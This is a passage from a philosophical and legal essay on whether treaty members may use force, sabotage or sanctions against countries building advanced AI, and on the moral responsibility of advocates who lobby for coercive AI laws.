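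The draft's first article goes beyond refusing to sell, because it allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. A shopkeeper may refuse to sell me a knife, but he can't forbid me to own one I made myself. The members would be claiming authority over things other countries already have, which would need a much better argument than controlling their own exports.

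A member may withdraw after giving a year's notice. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to sites the agency has approved, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other members may still use force if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. Force against a former member is easier to defend than force against a country that never joined, because the former member agreed to these terms when it signed. That consent carries less weight if a dictator gave it and an elected government wants to leave.

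Article XII and the terms on withdrawal are almost the same in Scher and colleagues' version of November 2025. The important difference is who does the reviewing. Their initial council consists of the United States and China, and the article doesn't require it to report to the other members. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil, it would make up half of the council judging the strike.

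Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go further than those of any past treaties they could find. They also mention ways to disable a departing country's chips without attacking it. China and the United States could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. If these mechanisms work, bombing a former member would usually be unnecessary, and so unjustified. The mechanisms would do little about a country that had never joined and had built its own chips.

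### What the law says

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. Article 35 requires the third state to accept an obligation in writing. The country hosting the company has not accepted the compute cap in writing, so the cap does not bind it.

A country that never joined a treaty may still have other duties. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farms in the United States. It said that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious damage of this kind in another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty under international law to take precautions against human extinction from AI, based partly on the right to life. If so, a country outside the treaty can't claim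 that its AI projects are of no legitimate concern to other countries.

But neglecting this duty does not make a country a lawful military target. Other states may respond to a breach by withholding benefits or suspending their own obligations, but not by bombing. The right to life also protects the technicians inside the data centre. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that this right typically permits lethal force only to prevent an imminent threat to human life.

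The UN Charter bans the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an actual armed attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait for the attack. In Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law?*, the lawyer Milanovic distinguishes three views. The strict view allows a state to use force only after it has been attacked. A more permissive view allows anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. The third allows preventive self-defence against a distant or hypothetical threat, which virtually all states and legal experts reject.

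The classic test of imminence comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces from Canada destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Statesman's *Self-defence* describes this as the standard that still prevails for anticipatory force. A ten-week training run does not meet it, because there is time to deliberate.

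Some lawyers read "imminent" more loosely. As Milanovic describes their view, an attack can be imminent if the attacker has the intent and capability to carry it out and this is the last window of opportunity to stop it. Yudkowsky could say that the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes before it exists, since nobody could stop it afterwards. That part of the test fits the AI case well, but the rest doesn't. The company's managers, who may hope to cure cancer, do not intend to attack anyone, and neither does the country that hosts them.

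So a strike under Article XII would almost certainly be illegal without the Security Council's approval, and the members couldn't make it legal by agreeing among themselves. Many lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot contract out of, and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with one. Threatening a country with airstrikes to make it join wouldn't bind it either, because Article 52 voids a treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force. Economic pressure does not void a treaty, so the sanctions that Scher and colleagues have in mind for reluctant countries would be legally safer.

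The lawful route is through the UN Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to the peace without waiting for an armed attack. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so the non-party would be bound through a treaty it did join, the UN Charter. However, each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the Council could never authorise a strike on Russia, and probably not on a close Russian ally. The draft treats an appeal to the Council as one of several things to try first, but an advocate who wanted to stay within the law would make the Council's approval a condition of using force.

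### The nuclear precedents

Much of the proposed treaty is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons. The NPT has no equivalent of Article XII. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear material and equipment. This history is a good precedent for denying chips to countries outside the treaty, but it gives little support for bombing them.

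Yudkowsky's example is Israel's attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, in June 1981. He says Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians dispute this, and some think the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The Security Council unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

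Osirak is also an odd precedent for enforcing a treaty on outsiders, because Iraq had joined the NPT and Israel had not. Syria had also joined when Israel destroyed a suspected reactor there in 2007. Neither attack led to a full-scale war, which somewhat reassures advocates, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Scher and colleagues add more recent cases. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. A group of UN human rights experts called those airstrikes a "blatant act of aggression", according to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. President Trump claimed to have "obliterated" the facilities, but on February 28, 2026, the United States began another military campaign against Iran. Just Security's *An Unserious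 Justification for an Unnecessary War* criticises the legal case that the United States then presented to the Security Council. These examples show that powerful states attack other countries' nuclear programs, but not that they were entitled to. The second campaign also suggests that one round of bombing may not be enough.

The best precedent for the treaty's terms on withdrawal is North Korea, which left the NPT and later tested a nuclear weapon, in 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions through Resolution 1718. The Security Council's authority came from the UN Charter, so it didn't matter that North Korea was no longer in the NPT. The sanctions failed to end the weapons programme, which is why the treaty's drafters want something stronger.

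### Kant on forcing states

A strike can be illegal and still be right, and the Times of Israel's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* reports that some people defended the attacks on Iran on that ground. Some of the moral theories are more permissive than the law, though not always in ways advocates would welcome.

Kant thought that people living without a government may force each other to set one up. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he denies that states may force each other under a common government, because each already has a lawful constitution of its own. He wanted a voluntary league that states could leave. On this view, treaty members may invite a country to join but may not bomb it for refusing. They also may not make leaving as difficult as the draft does.

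Yet Kant also says, in *The Science of Right*, that a state may go to war against another that threatens it, as long as no common law governs them. He counts military preparations as a threat, and even an alarming growth in a neighbour's power. A superintelligence would be a more alarming growth in power than any before it. But each state would be judging its own case, which Kant found intolerable between neighbours who disagreed about a boundary. He regarded the right to make war as a symptom of lawlessness that states ought to escape. A Kantian could perhaps excuse a strike by a frightened country, but would be uneasy about a treaty that made such strikes routine.

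### Accountable preventive force

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that preventive force can sometimes be right if the states that use it are held accountable. Under their proposal, a state that wants to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council, and an impartial body would investigate afterwards. The attackers would pay for the attack if it was found unjustified, and the states that opposed it would share the costs if it was found justified. This would give both sides a reason to be honest about the evidence. If the Council blocked a justified action, a coalition of democracies could decide under similar rules.

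Article XII meets only part of this standard. It requires a public explanation and a review, but no approval beforehand and no compensation for the country that was hit, even if the evidence was wrong. The reviewers are all members of the treaty. Adding compensation would be simple, and it would make members more careful about bombing a harmless site, such as one running weather models. The coalition of democracies is a worse fit for AI because it would exclude China, which Scher and colleagues consider essential.

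Such rules would also address a worry about precedent. An analysis in Fair Observer warns that after the attacks on Iran, other states will apply "their own thresholds of existential risk" to their adversaries. Any government can call a rival's data centre a threat to humanity. If a credible outside body has to agree that the threat is real, the excuse is much less useful to a government that only wants to hurt its rival.

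### Is it preventive war?

Most just war theorists distinguish pre-emptive war, which forestalls an enemy who is about to strike, from preventive war, which is aimed at an enemy who might become dangerous later. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allows a state to strike first if the enemy has shown an intent to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. He rejects wars fought merely because a rival is growing stronger.

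One reason against preventive war is that the rival may never choose to attack. Another is that the people such a war kills have usually done nothing yet to lose their right to life. A soldier polishing his boots in peacetime is threatening nobody, and a war to stop what his government might order in ten years would kill him for a decision that neither he nor his government has made.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty to kill everybody even if its builders mean well, so waiting for evidence of hostile intent would make no sense. A closer comparison is a country about to start a badly designed nuclear reactor upwind of its neighbours. The neighbours could object without accusing it of planning a war, and if the reactor were certain to melt down, many people would let them disable it.

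That answers the objection about intent, but the case for force then depends on the evidence that the reactor is badly designed. The company's run abroad is no larger than the one behind gpt-oss-120B, which ended harmlessly. Few people would accept a strike on a reactor the same size as several safe ones just because future reactors of that size might be worse. The case for force would be stronger against a frontier project that independent scientists thought had a substantial chance of killing everyone. Article XII would permit force against both that project and the company's run.

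Enforcing a treaty against countries that never joined may also be unfair. One critic of the TIME article imagined Uganda training an AI model to cure a disease plaguing the country, and foreigners bombing the project under a treaty Uganda had never signed. The countries enforcing the treaty might already have profited from years of AI development. If they want Uganda to give up the model for their safety, they should at least help it treat the disease. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive to join. That access could also be fair compensation for a poor country.

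### The people who depend on the data centre

An airstrike on a data centre might kill guards and cleaners as well as engineers, and it would also harm people who rely on the centre's services. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AI agents now manage complex tasks in emergency response, transport, telecommunications, banking and healthcare. On October 20, 2025, a fault at one Amazon data centre in Virginia set off more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banks, logistics and government offices, according to FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025). That fault did not involve an attack, and damage from an airstrike would probably take much longer to repair.

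Many deontologists accept the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that someone foresees but does not intend as less serious than harm that they intend. A pilot who bombs a data centre to destroy its chips does not need a cleaner inside to die. The doctrine still forbids him to drop the bomb unless the good he is protecting outweighs her death and there is no safer way to protect it. A patient who dies because the strike makes a hospital's systems fail has the same kind of complaint as the cleaner, even if he is hundreds of miles away. The draft's promise to minimise civilian harm "subject to mission requirements" is therefore too weak, and it should rule out some strikes altogether.

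The draft asks members to keep their AI chips away from other computer hardware where they can. This would make strikes on members less harmful, but a country that hasn't joined has no reason to do the same, and might prefer to put its chips under a hospital to deter a strike. Warning the staff to leave would save lives, but it would also give the company time to move the chips, since two thousand H100s usually come in about 250 servers, which would fit in a few lorries.

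### Sabotage without a treaty

Some people expect countries to attack each other's AI projects whether or not there is a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). According to the summary in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before the rival could turn a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome. If both sides know this, the argument goes, neither will race for superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

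The methods range from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs, which could cut off electricity to people who have never used the AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford doubts that the deterrence would hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine a country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless".

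Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't justify sabotage, just as knowing that burglars will rob an unlocked house doesn't justify the burglary. A saboteur also has a weaker moral case than the members of a treaty, who have given up the dangerous activity themselves. The United States would be in a poor position to bomb a Chinese laboratory for racing towards superintelligence if an American laboratory were doing the same. And covert sabotage comes with no published rule, statement of reasons or review.

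On the other hand, a cyberattack that spoils a training run by corrupting a few files kills nobody. If either would work, a deontologist should prefer that attack, even unauthorised, to a carefully reviewed airstrike that kills forty technicians. A treaty improves how states decide to use force, but it can't make up for their using far too much of it.

The deterrence argument also mixes two fears that call for different remedies. A country might fear that a rival will control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce this fear, and with it the risk of a preventive war, by showing that it would not pose an existential threat to its adversaries even if it had very powerful AI. If that worked, attacking its data centres would be unnecessary. But these assurances would not help people who fear that nobody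 will be able to control a superintelligence. They would need to see the project stopped or convincing evidence that it is safe.

### From refusing to sell to dropping bombs

The measures that members might take against a non-party run roughly as follows, from the easiest to justify to the hardest.

| Measure | Main objection | When it could be justified |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell AI chips | Shuts the country out of useful technology | If there is a serious risk and the rule treats non-parties alike |
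| Visa bans and asset freezes on those running the project | Punishes people without a trial | If they know the risk, and can appeal |
| Restricting ordinary advanced chips | Burdens schools, hospitals and businesses | If the country would otherwise turn the chips to dangerous training |
| Broad trade sanctions | Impoverishes people with no part in the project | If narrower measures have failed and food and medicine are exempt |
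| Sabotage or seizure of chips | Uses force on another country's territory or property | If the project is dangerous and an outside body agrees |
| Airstrike on a country without nuclear weapons | Kills people and may start a war | If a catastrophe is likely, close and otherwise unstoppable |
| Airstrike on a nuclear-armed country | Risks killing millions of bystanders | Only if the danger from AI is greater than the danger of nuclear war |

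Chip denial comes first because nobody has a right to buy what others don't want to sell. The members do coerce their own exporters, but those exporters can vote and go to court. Restrictions on ordinary processors are harder to defend. If the members make nearly all the world's chips, these restrictions could come close to the kind of refusal to trade that Anderson counts as coercive, so the members would need strong evidence that the non-member was misusing the processors.

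It is debatable whether broad sanctions are easier to justify than sabotage. Yudkowsky concedes in an addendum to his article that an effective treaty may mean "sanctions that will starve families". Sanctions are legal more often than sabotage and easier to reverse, but a long embargo can kill far more people, most of them poor, than a cyberattack on one building. An advocate who objects to airstrikes but not to a food embargo is giving too much weight to visible violence.

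The last row depends heavily on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. Suppose a nuclear-armed country runs a project with a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. An airstrike would only halve that chance, because the country might rebuild underground, and would have a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 1 billion. The strike would lower the average person's risk of dying from AI by 0.5 percentage points but raise their risk of dying in a nuclear war by about 0.6 points, leaving them slightly worse off. People living in the two countries would be much worse off. If the project had a 90% chance of killing everyone, the same strike would lower each person's risk from AI by 45 points, and it would be hard to tell the people it might save that they had no right to ask for it.

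## Does a state's legitimacy clear the people who lobbied for its laws?

Suppose the country in the training-run case is a legitimate democracy. Its legislature held hearings, listened to AI companies and their critics, and passed the compute cap by a clear majority. The police arrested the two engineers who chained the doors, and a court sent them to prison for two years. Five years later, scientists establish that no model of that size could have done serious harm, so the law that sent the engineers to prison protected nobody.

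Most people wouldn't blame an officer who arrested them under an AI law, because the law came out of a fair process and it wasn't the officer's job to decide how dangerous AI is. An advocate who spent two years writing letters supporting the law seems to have a weaker defense, because she was trying to influence that decision. She can still say that the legislature made it, and that even good legislatures make mistakes.

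### The jailer who knows better

David Estlund's defence of people who follow orders, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, applies well to the officer. Estlund imagines Jason, a jailer who has watched a trial on television and knows that the convict is innocent. The trial was fair, but the jury made an honest mistake. Jason could let the man escape his 20-year sentence without anyone finding out it was deliberate. Estlund thinks Jason may keep him locked up, and even has a duty to. In a milder version, the convict really did embezzle $1,000, but the court gave him 20 years when any sentence above five would be indefensible. Estlund thinks Jason may enforce all 20.

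Jason's defence is that the question of guilt "has been duly looked after elsewhere". The court made an honest and competent attempt to punish only the guilty, so its error was an honest mistake. A fair procedure isn't enough without that attempt. Estlund imagines a community that votes on whom to imprison. Everyone, including the defendant, gets one vote, and people are free to vote against political opponents and business competitors. Nobody is trying to find out who is guilty, so Jason would have no good reason to carry out the result.

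Even after a fair trial, Jason may not torture anyone, and he need not enforce a punishment that is "not even close" to what would be just if the convict were guilty. He may have to protest first, through whatever channels exist.

By this standard, the officer in the training-run case did nothing wrong, provided the legislature honestly tried to find out whether large training runs were dangerous. He would have a much weaker defence if the legislature had passed the cap as a favour to the country's biggest AI company, which wanted to get rid of smaller rivals. That would be too much like the vote on whom to imprison.

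Some people think this lets officials off too easily. *Promises and Following Orders* (2013) argues that swearing to obey doesn't excuse soldiers or police officers who enforce unjust laws. Estlund can agree, because his argument depends on how the order came about, not on an oath. Jeff McMahan's objection is harder to answer. He thinks it would certainly be wrong to execute someone you know is innocent, whatever your job requires, and it may be wrong to punish them at all. Estlund replies that his critics must either tell jailers to ignore verdicts they disagree with or explain why only a death sentence is different. That is a good reply, but it is still hard to excuse imprisoning an innocent person for fifteen years because the trial was fair.

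Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, admits that his view "intuitively rankles" and that a grave enough wrong, such as carrying out an order that would contribute to the collapse of civilisation, must end the duty to obey. He also focuses on cases where the authority has already considered all the evidence the soldier has. So if the officer had a test report showing that the model was harmless, and the legislature had never seen it, the officer couldn't use this defence without at least passing the report on.

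### Why the advocate can't use the jailer's defence

The officer can say that other people were checking whether the cap was just. The advocate was one of those people. If she says the legislators were checking, and they say they relied on campaigners like her, then perhaps nobody was, and the officer's defence fails too. A juror who votes to convict without listening to the evidence can't excuse himself by saying the trial was fair, because he made it less fair.

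An advocate shares in a wrong only if someone commits one, and on Estlund's view the officer didn't. But Estlund still thinks that an unjust order wrongs its victims, and that those who gave the order are responsible for the wrong, not the person who obeyed it. The state therefore wronged the engineers, and the advocate contributed to that. If Estlund is mistaken and the officer should have refused, the advocate contributed to the officer's wrong as well.

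The state's legitimacy still helps the advocate in one way, because a legislature can't make an informed decision unless people are free to argue in front of it, including some who are honestly mistaken. In another of Estlund's examples, a prosecutor persuades a jury to condemn an innocent man to death. Estlund says nobody behaved badly, because the prosecutor believed his case. An advocate may likewise argue for one side and leave the other to her opponents.

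But a prosecutor mustn't hide evidence that would help the defendant, and every defendant in a serious trial should have a lawyer. Political debate has neither guarantee. Large AI companies can hire lobbyists, while a small university laboratory that the cap would also affect may have nobody to speak for it. An advocate who knows this should mention the cap's effect on the laboratory herself.

Whether she did wrong therefore depends heavily on how she argued and what she knew. Philosophers have proposed several standards for people who campaign for coercive laws, some much stricter than others.

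### Thinking like a legislator

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that citizens should ideally think of themselves "as if they were legislators" and ask which laws it would be most reasonable to pass, for reasons that other free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. He calls this part of a duty of civility, which applies to fundamental political questions. Judges, officials and candidates must follow the duty in what they say in public, and other citizens fulfil it mainly by holding them to it. The duty is only moral, since legal enforcement would violate freedom of speech.

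The duty leaves people free to say what they like in the media, universities and churches, so it doesn't cover most arguments about AI on blogs and podcasts. It can apply when a campaigner writes a candidate's speech or asks a legislator for a vote, but only if the law in question is fundamental enough. An ordinary licensing law may not be, but a ban on publishing AI research probably is, because it restricts a basic liberty.

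The imagined legislator is the most useful part for an AI campaigner, because a legislator has to vote on a whole bill. That includes clauses the slogan "Stop dangerous AI" leaves out, such as the ten-year prison term and the weeks before a court can intervene. If the campaigner wouldn't vote for those clauses herself, she should say so when she asks a legislator to support the bill.

Audi goes further in *The Place of Religious Argument in a Free and Democratic Society*, arguing that people should not support a law that restricts others unless they have, and are willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. A secular reason is one that doesn't depend on God or religious authority. It must also motivate them enough that they would support the law without any religious reason. He treats both requirements as prima facie obligations. In his example, a group that wants to make circumcision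 compulsory for religious reasons shouldn't campaign with statistics about cervical cancer that it doesn't find convincing.

AI campaigners can usually find a secular reason, since almost everyone wants to avoid being killed, but their motives can still be a problem. Suppose the head of an AI company asks for licences because of the danger of biological weapons, but would lose interest if the licences didn't also keep out small competitors. He fails Audi's test even if the danger is real. An activist who fears extinction, but warns legislators about job losses that she privately thinks are exaggerated, is hiding an adequate reason behind a bad one. She may start with jobs if she is sincerely worried about both.

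People often misjudge their own motives. Audi suggests taking each reason away in turn and asking whether you would still hold the same view. An advocate could ask herself whether she would still want the cap if she learned that large models were safe. If she would, perhaps because she dislikes AI art or technology billionaires, then safety isn't her main reason. Audi adds that opponents can help by noticing things about our motives that we overlook.

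The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes one weaker version of this standard. A citizen only has to reasonably believe that there is a plausible secular case for the law and be prepared to offer it, even if she is persuaded by a different one.

Critics doubt that such rules prevent much oppression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a theologian who defended burning heretics in Spain because they endangered the peace of the kingdom. Almost everyone likewise accepts public safety as a reason for laws, and governments have used it to defend terrible ones. But Audi's principle requires an "adequate" reason, so an AI advocate who appeals to safety needs evidence that the law would make people safer.

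### Is it enough to try?

The philosopher Christopher Eberle thinks that Audi and Rawls ask too much. In his 2002 book *Religious Convictions in Liberal Politics*, which Gaus reviews in a paper of the same name, Eberle accepts that citizens should try to find a justification for a coercive law that the people it coerces could accept. But he denies that they should withhold support for the law if they fail to find one.

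He still requires a citizen to have a justification she judges sound and to explain it to the people she wants to coerce. She must also look for reasons that connect with their beliefs, listen to their criticisms and try to learn from them, and refuse to endorse any law that violates their integrity. If she has done all this and they still disagree, she may support the law anyway.

Gaus replies that if I have no good reason to accept your law, I am simply subject to your power, however hard you tried to persuade me.

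Suppose the advocate argues with Clara, who has studied AI risk, thinks it is very small, and would rather have no law than a licence. The advocate sends Clara the best evidence, reads her replies, drops two arguments that Clara has refuted, and asks the drafters to exempt academic work that poses little danger. Clara still opposes the licence. Eberle would let the advocate support it, but Gaus would say that Clara is being forced to live by someone else's opinion.

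Gaus has a legitimate complaint about the law if one accepts his demanding theory of when laws are justified. But Eberle's standard is a better guide to how an advocate should behave, because an advocate can control how honestly she argues but not whether Clara agrees. His standard is also easier to accept for AI than for religion. Eberle would let believers coerce people who, he admits, have no good reason of their own to accept the law. Clara can examine the evidence about AI for herself, and if it is good, it gives her a reason of her own to accept the law.

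More worryingly, Eberle compares coercing fellow citizens to stopping a genocidal politician, who must be stopped even if he can't see why. Gaus finds this a disturbing model for how citizens should treat each other. An advocate who thinks AI might kill everyone could easily start to see its developers that way and stop listening to them, which would mean giving up the part of Eberle's standard that makes it respectable.

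### Huemer's case for doing nothing

Michael Huemer would tell the advocate to stop campaigning. *In Praise of Passivity* (Huemer 2012) starts with the death of George Washington, whose doctors drained more than half his blood. They were respected experts who followed standard practice, but they didn't understand the disease. Huemer thinks voters, activists and politicians are in the same position when they try to fix society.

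He doesn't think much of political experts either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from hundreds of them over fifteen years. Even the best did only slightly better than chance, and events they called certain happened less than 80% of the time.

Huemer concludes that nobody should forcibly restrict other people unless nearly all experts, debating freely, agree that the restriction is worthwhile. The rule covers citizens as well as officials, because he regards a vote for a policy as a request to impose it by force. Bans on murder and theft meet this standard, but drug laws, gun control, minimum wages and immigration restrictions don't, because experts disagree about them.

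Most proposals for AI regulation would fail too. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly a hundred experts wrote in January 2025, described wide disagreement about whether people might lose control of AI. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought the likelihood was modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 56% of American AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. That majority is far from a consensus, and it doesn't show support for any particular law.

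Informed people still disagreed in 2026. Amodei opposed a pause, while MIRI's researchers favoured a worldwide ban. So a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP clearly fails Huemer's test. A law against knowingly helping a terrorist build a virus with AI would pass, and a duty to report serious accidents might come close to passing.

It is less clear that the rule favours doing nothing. Huemer supports that claim with the example of a woman at a bus stop who is about to take a pill. I am responsible for what happens if I snatch it away and it turns out to be her heart medicine, but not if I leave her alone and it turns out to be poison. But the woman is risking only her own life. Suppose instead she is about to empty a drum of chemicals into the town's reservoir, and chemists disagree about whether the chemicals are poisonous. Few people would tell a bystander to wait until the chemists agreed.

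The story about Washington's doctors also counts against AI developers. If large changes to a complicated system that nobody understands usually do harm, then adding machines that are smarter than people looks like a bad idea. Huemer could reply that his rule restricts only force, and that developers don't use any. This defence works well for someone who sells a new kind of telephone, but poorly for someone who exposes strangers to a serious risk of death without their consent.

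A government that does not regulate AI companies may still use force on their behalf, for example by taxing people to subsidise data centres. Someone who followed Huemer's rule consistently would have to oppose such subsidies unless nearly all experts supported them. The same goes for export controls on chips, which many people who dislike AI regulation favour.

Huemer suggests that a legislature could approximate his rule by requiring a 70% vote to pass a law and only 30% to repeal it. In the US House of Representatives, 305 of the 435 members would have to vote for the FRONTIER Act, and 131 could later repeal it. This would probably prevent many bad laws, and waiting is often harmless because a legislature can act next year. But waiting for experts to agree is useless if they will agree about a catastrophe only after it has happened. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep a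 controversy going, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies employ many of the experts whose agreement the rule requires.

A more sensible rule would ask for broader expert agreement the harsher the law, as with defensive force.

Huemer also suspects that many activists care less about justice than about seeing themselves as people who promote it. He offers a good test of sincerity, which is how hard an activist works to find out what helps. Someone who wants to help will make that effort because a mistake would waste all her other work, while someone who wants to feel noble needs only strong beliefs and will get angry when people question them. By this test, an advocate who has spent two years on letters and one afternoon reading her critics has reason to question her motives.

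### Acting on a view that turns out to be wrong

Hardly anyone could campaign if doing so required certainty of being right. In *Responsive Government and Duties of Conscience*, Hughes (2014) argues that citizens often have a duty to try to change the law, even though some of them will be mistaken.

Hughes starts with a tax system that pays for important public services but distributes them unfairly. If I benefit from the services and refuse to pay, I am a free-rider, but if I pay willingly and do nothing else, I willingly take part in an injustice. Hughes thinks I can avoid both wrongs only by genuinely trying to change the system, usually while still paying.

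The advocate is in a similar position. She thinks the law unjustly allows AI companies to endanger her neighbours, but she can't reasonably reject all the rules of property and business those companies depend on. If she only follows those rules, she treats her neighbours as if their safety didn't matter. Lobbying lets her respect both the law and her neighbours.

In the case at the start of this discussion, though, her neighbours were never in danger. Hughes thinks it would still have been wrong for her to do nothing. If I believe I owe a friend money and decide not to pay, I treat him disrespectfully even if I actually owe him nothing. He argues that when people justifiably believe a new law would relieve an injustice, ignoring that belief is worse than promoting a law that turns out to be harmful. People who promote the harmful law have an excuse, because their mistake about the facts was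 justified.

Hughes excuses sincere people only if they have a "sensible" argument, one with justified factual premises and no logical fallacies. Its moral premises may be mistaken, but only if acting against them would be worse than acting on them. An advocate who relied on the best available studies of large training runs would qualify even if the studies were wrong, but one who relied on a frightening video probably wouldn't.

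This is more convincing than Huemer's advice to stay out of politics, but an excuse does little for the engineers, who lost the same two years whether or not the advocate was careful. Hughes's argument also implies that once the advocate learns the cap was needless, and so believes the law is unjust, she has a duty to try to change it. Because she helped pass it, she has more reason than most people to campaign for its repeal and for the engineers' compensation.

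The advocate's opponents have duties of conscience too. If Clara thinks the existing law is just, she has a duty to defend it. Hughes therefore wants governments to be responsive, meaning that people with sensible arguments can realistically hope to change the law. The right to vote and speak is not enough if an entrenched majority never listens. Hughes says people who know they can't change anything aren't really trying to, just as someone who flaps his arms isn't really trying to fly.

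So an advocate should avoid laws that make their own flaws hard to correct, such as a ban on publishing AI research. A treaty council made up of the United States and China would be worse for a researcher in Brazil, who can't vote for either government. Estlund similarly thinks citizens owe soldiers a free and often adversarial debate, so that if the country fights an unjust war, it is at least an honest mistake. An advocate owes the same to the police officers who will have to enforce her law, so she should want her critics to get a good hearing.

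### If a worse government gets the powers

Besides making honest mistakes, a state could use its new powers to control people it dislikes. In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, one opponent argued that the global governance needed to enforce a worldwide pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. In the discussion that followed, the same writer put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if the pause worked, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from failing to align AI at 1% to 2%.

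If we take the middle of each range, tyranny is about 23 times as likely as the catastrophe the pause is meant to prevent. The pause would then be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than a twenty-third as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone could accept the same 35% chance of tyranny and still prefer the pause.

One critic replied that talk of the pause "working" was far too vague, because a new world body with its own military powers that monitored and stopped chip production would be very different from a standard treaty. The critic also couldn't think of many treaties that had backfired, though most achieve less than their supporters hope. This is a strong reply, because the estimate of 30% to 40% seems to depend on imagining such a world body. People who want AI regulation often fear tyranny too, since a government or company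 with far better AI than anyone else might stay in power forever.

The risk depends on what advocates ask for. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training runs by making computing power traceable and restricting access to it. The draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let an agency track the employment and whereabouts of people who used to work in restricted fields. A dictator would get some use out of knowing where chips are, but much more out of the records on researchers, which secret police could use to find them.

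If a later government abuses these powers, its officials are the main wrongdoers. But their free choice doesn't clear the advocate if she could have foreseen the abuse and done something to prevent it. In 2008 the British government froze assets of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki under an act passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The use of an anti-terrorism act on a bank shocked many people. But the act openly allowed the government to freeze assets to protect the economy, so anyone who had campaigned for it and read it carefully could have foreseen this use.

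Suppose a licensing office works well for ten years, until a dictator seizes power and uses it to shut down companies that won't help him spy on people. The advocate who campaigned for the office bears little blame, especially if the dictator could have set up the same office by decree. An advocate who asks existing dictatorships to monitor their AI researchers bears much more, because those governments already imprison their critics and the monitoring would give them another way to find those critics.

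Vague demands are risky too. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that campaigning for a generic pause could make an indefinite ban more likely. Some moratoriums ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others became permanent laws. One commenter agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but replied, correctly, that it doesn't follow that campaigning for a pause carries a substantial risk of totalitarianism. Still, an advocate can easily reduce the risk of an indefinite ban by asking for an expiry date and saying who could extend the pause and on what evidence.

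### What the law lets lobbyists do

American antitrust law forbids companies from conspiring against their competitors but generally lets them ask the government to restrict those competitors. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

In the first case, from 1961, railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry. The firm disguised the railroads' material as the opinions of independent citizens and civic groups. The railroads also persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The Court held that this campaign didn't violate antitrust law, even if the railroads' only purpose was to hurt the truckers. In the second, from 1965, the Court confirmed that companies may jointly lobby public officials even if they intend to eliminate competition.

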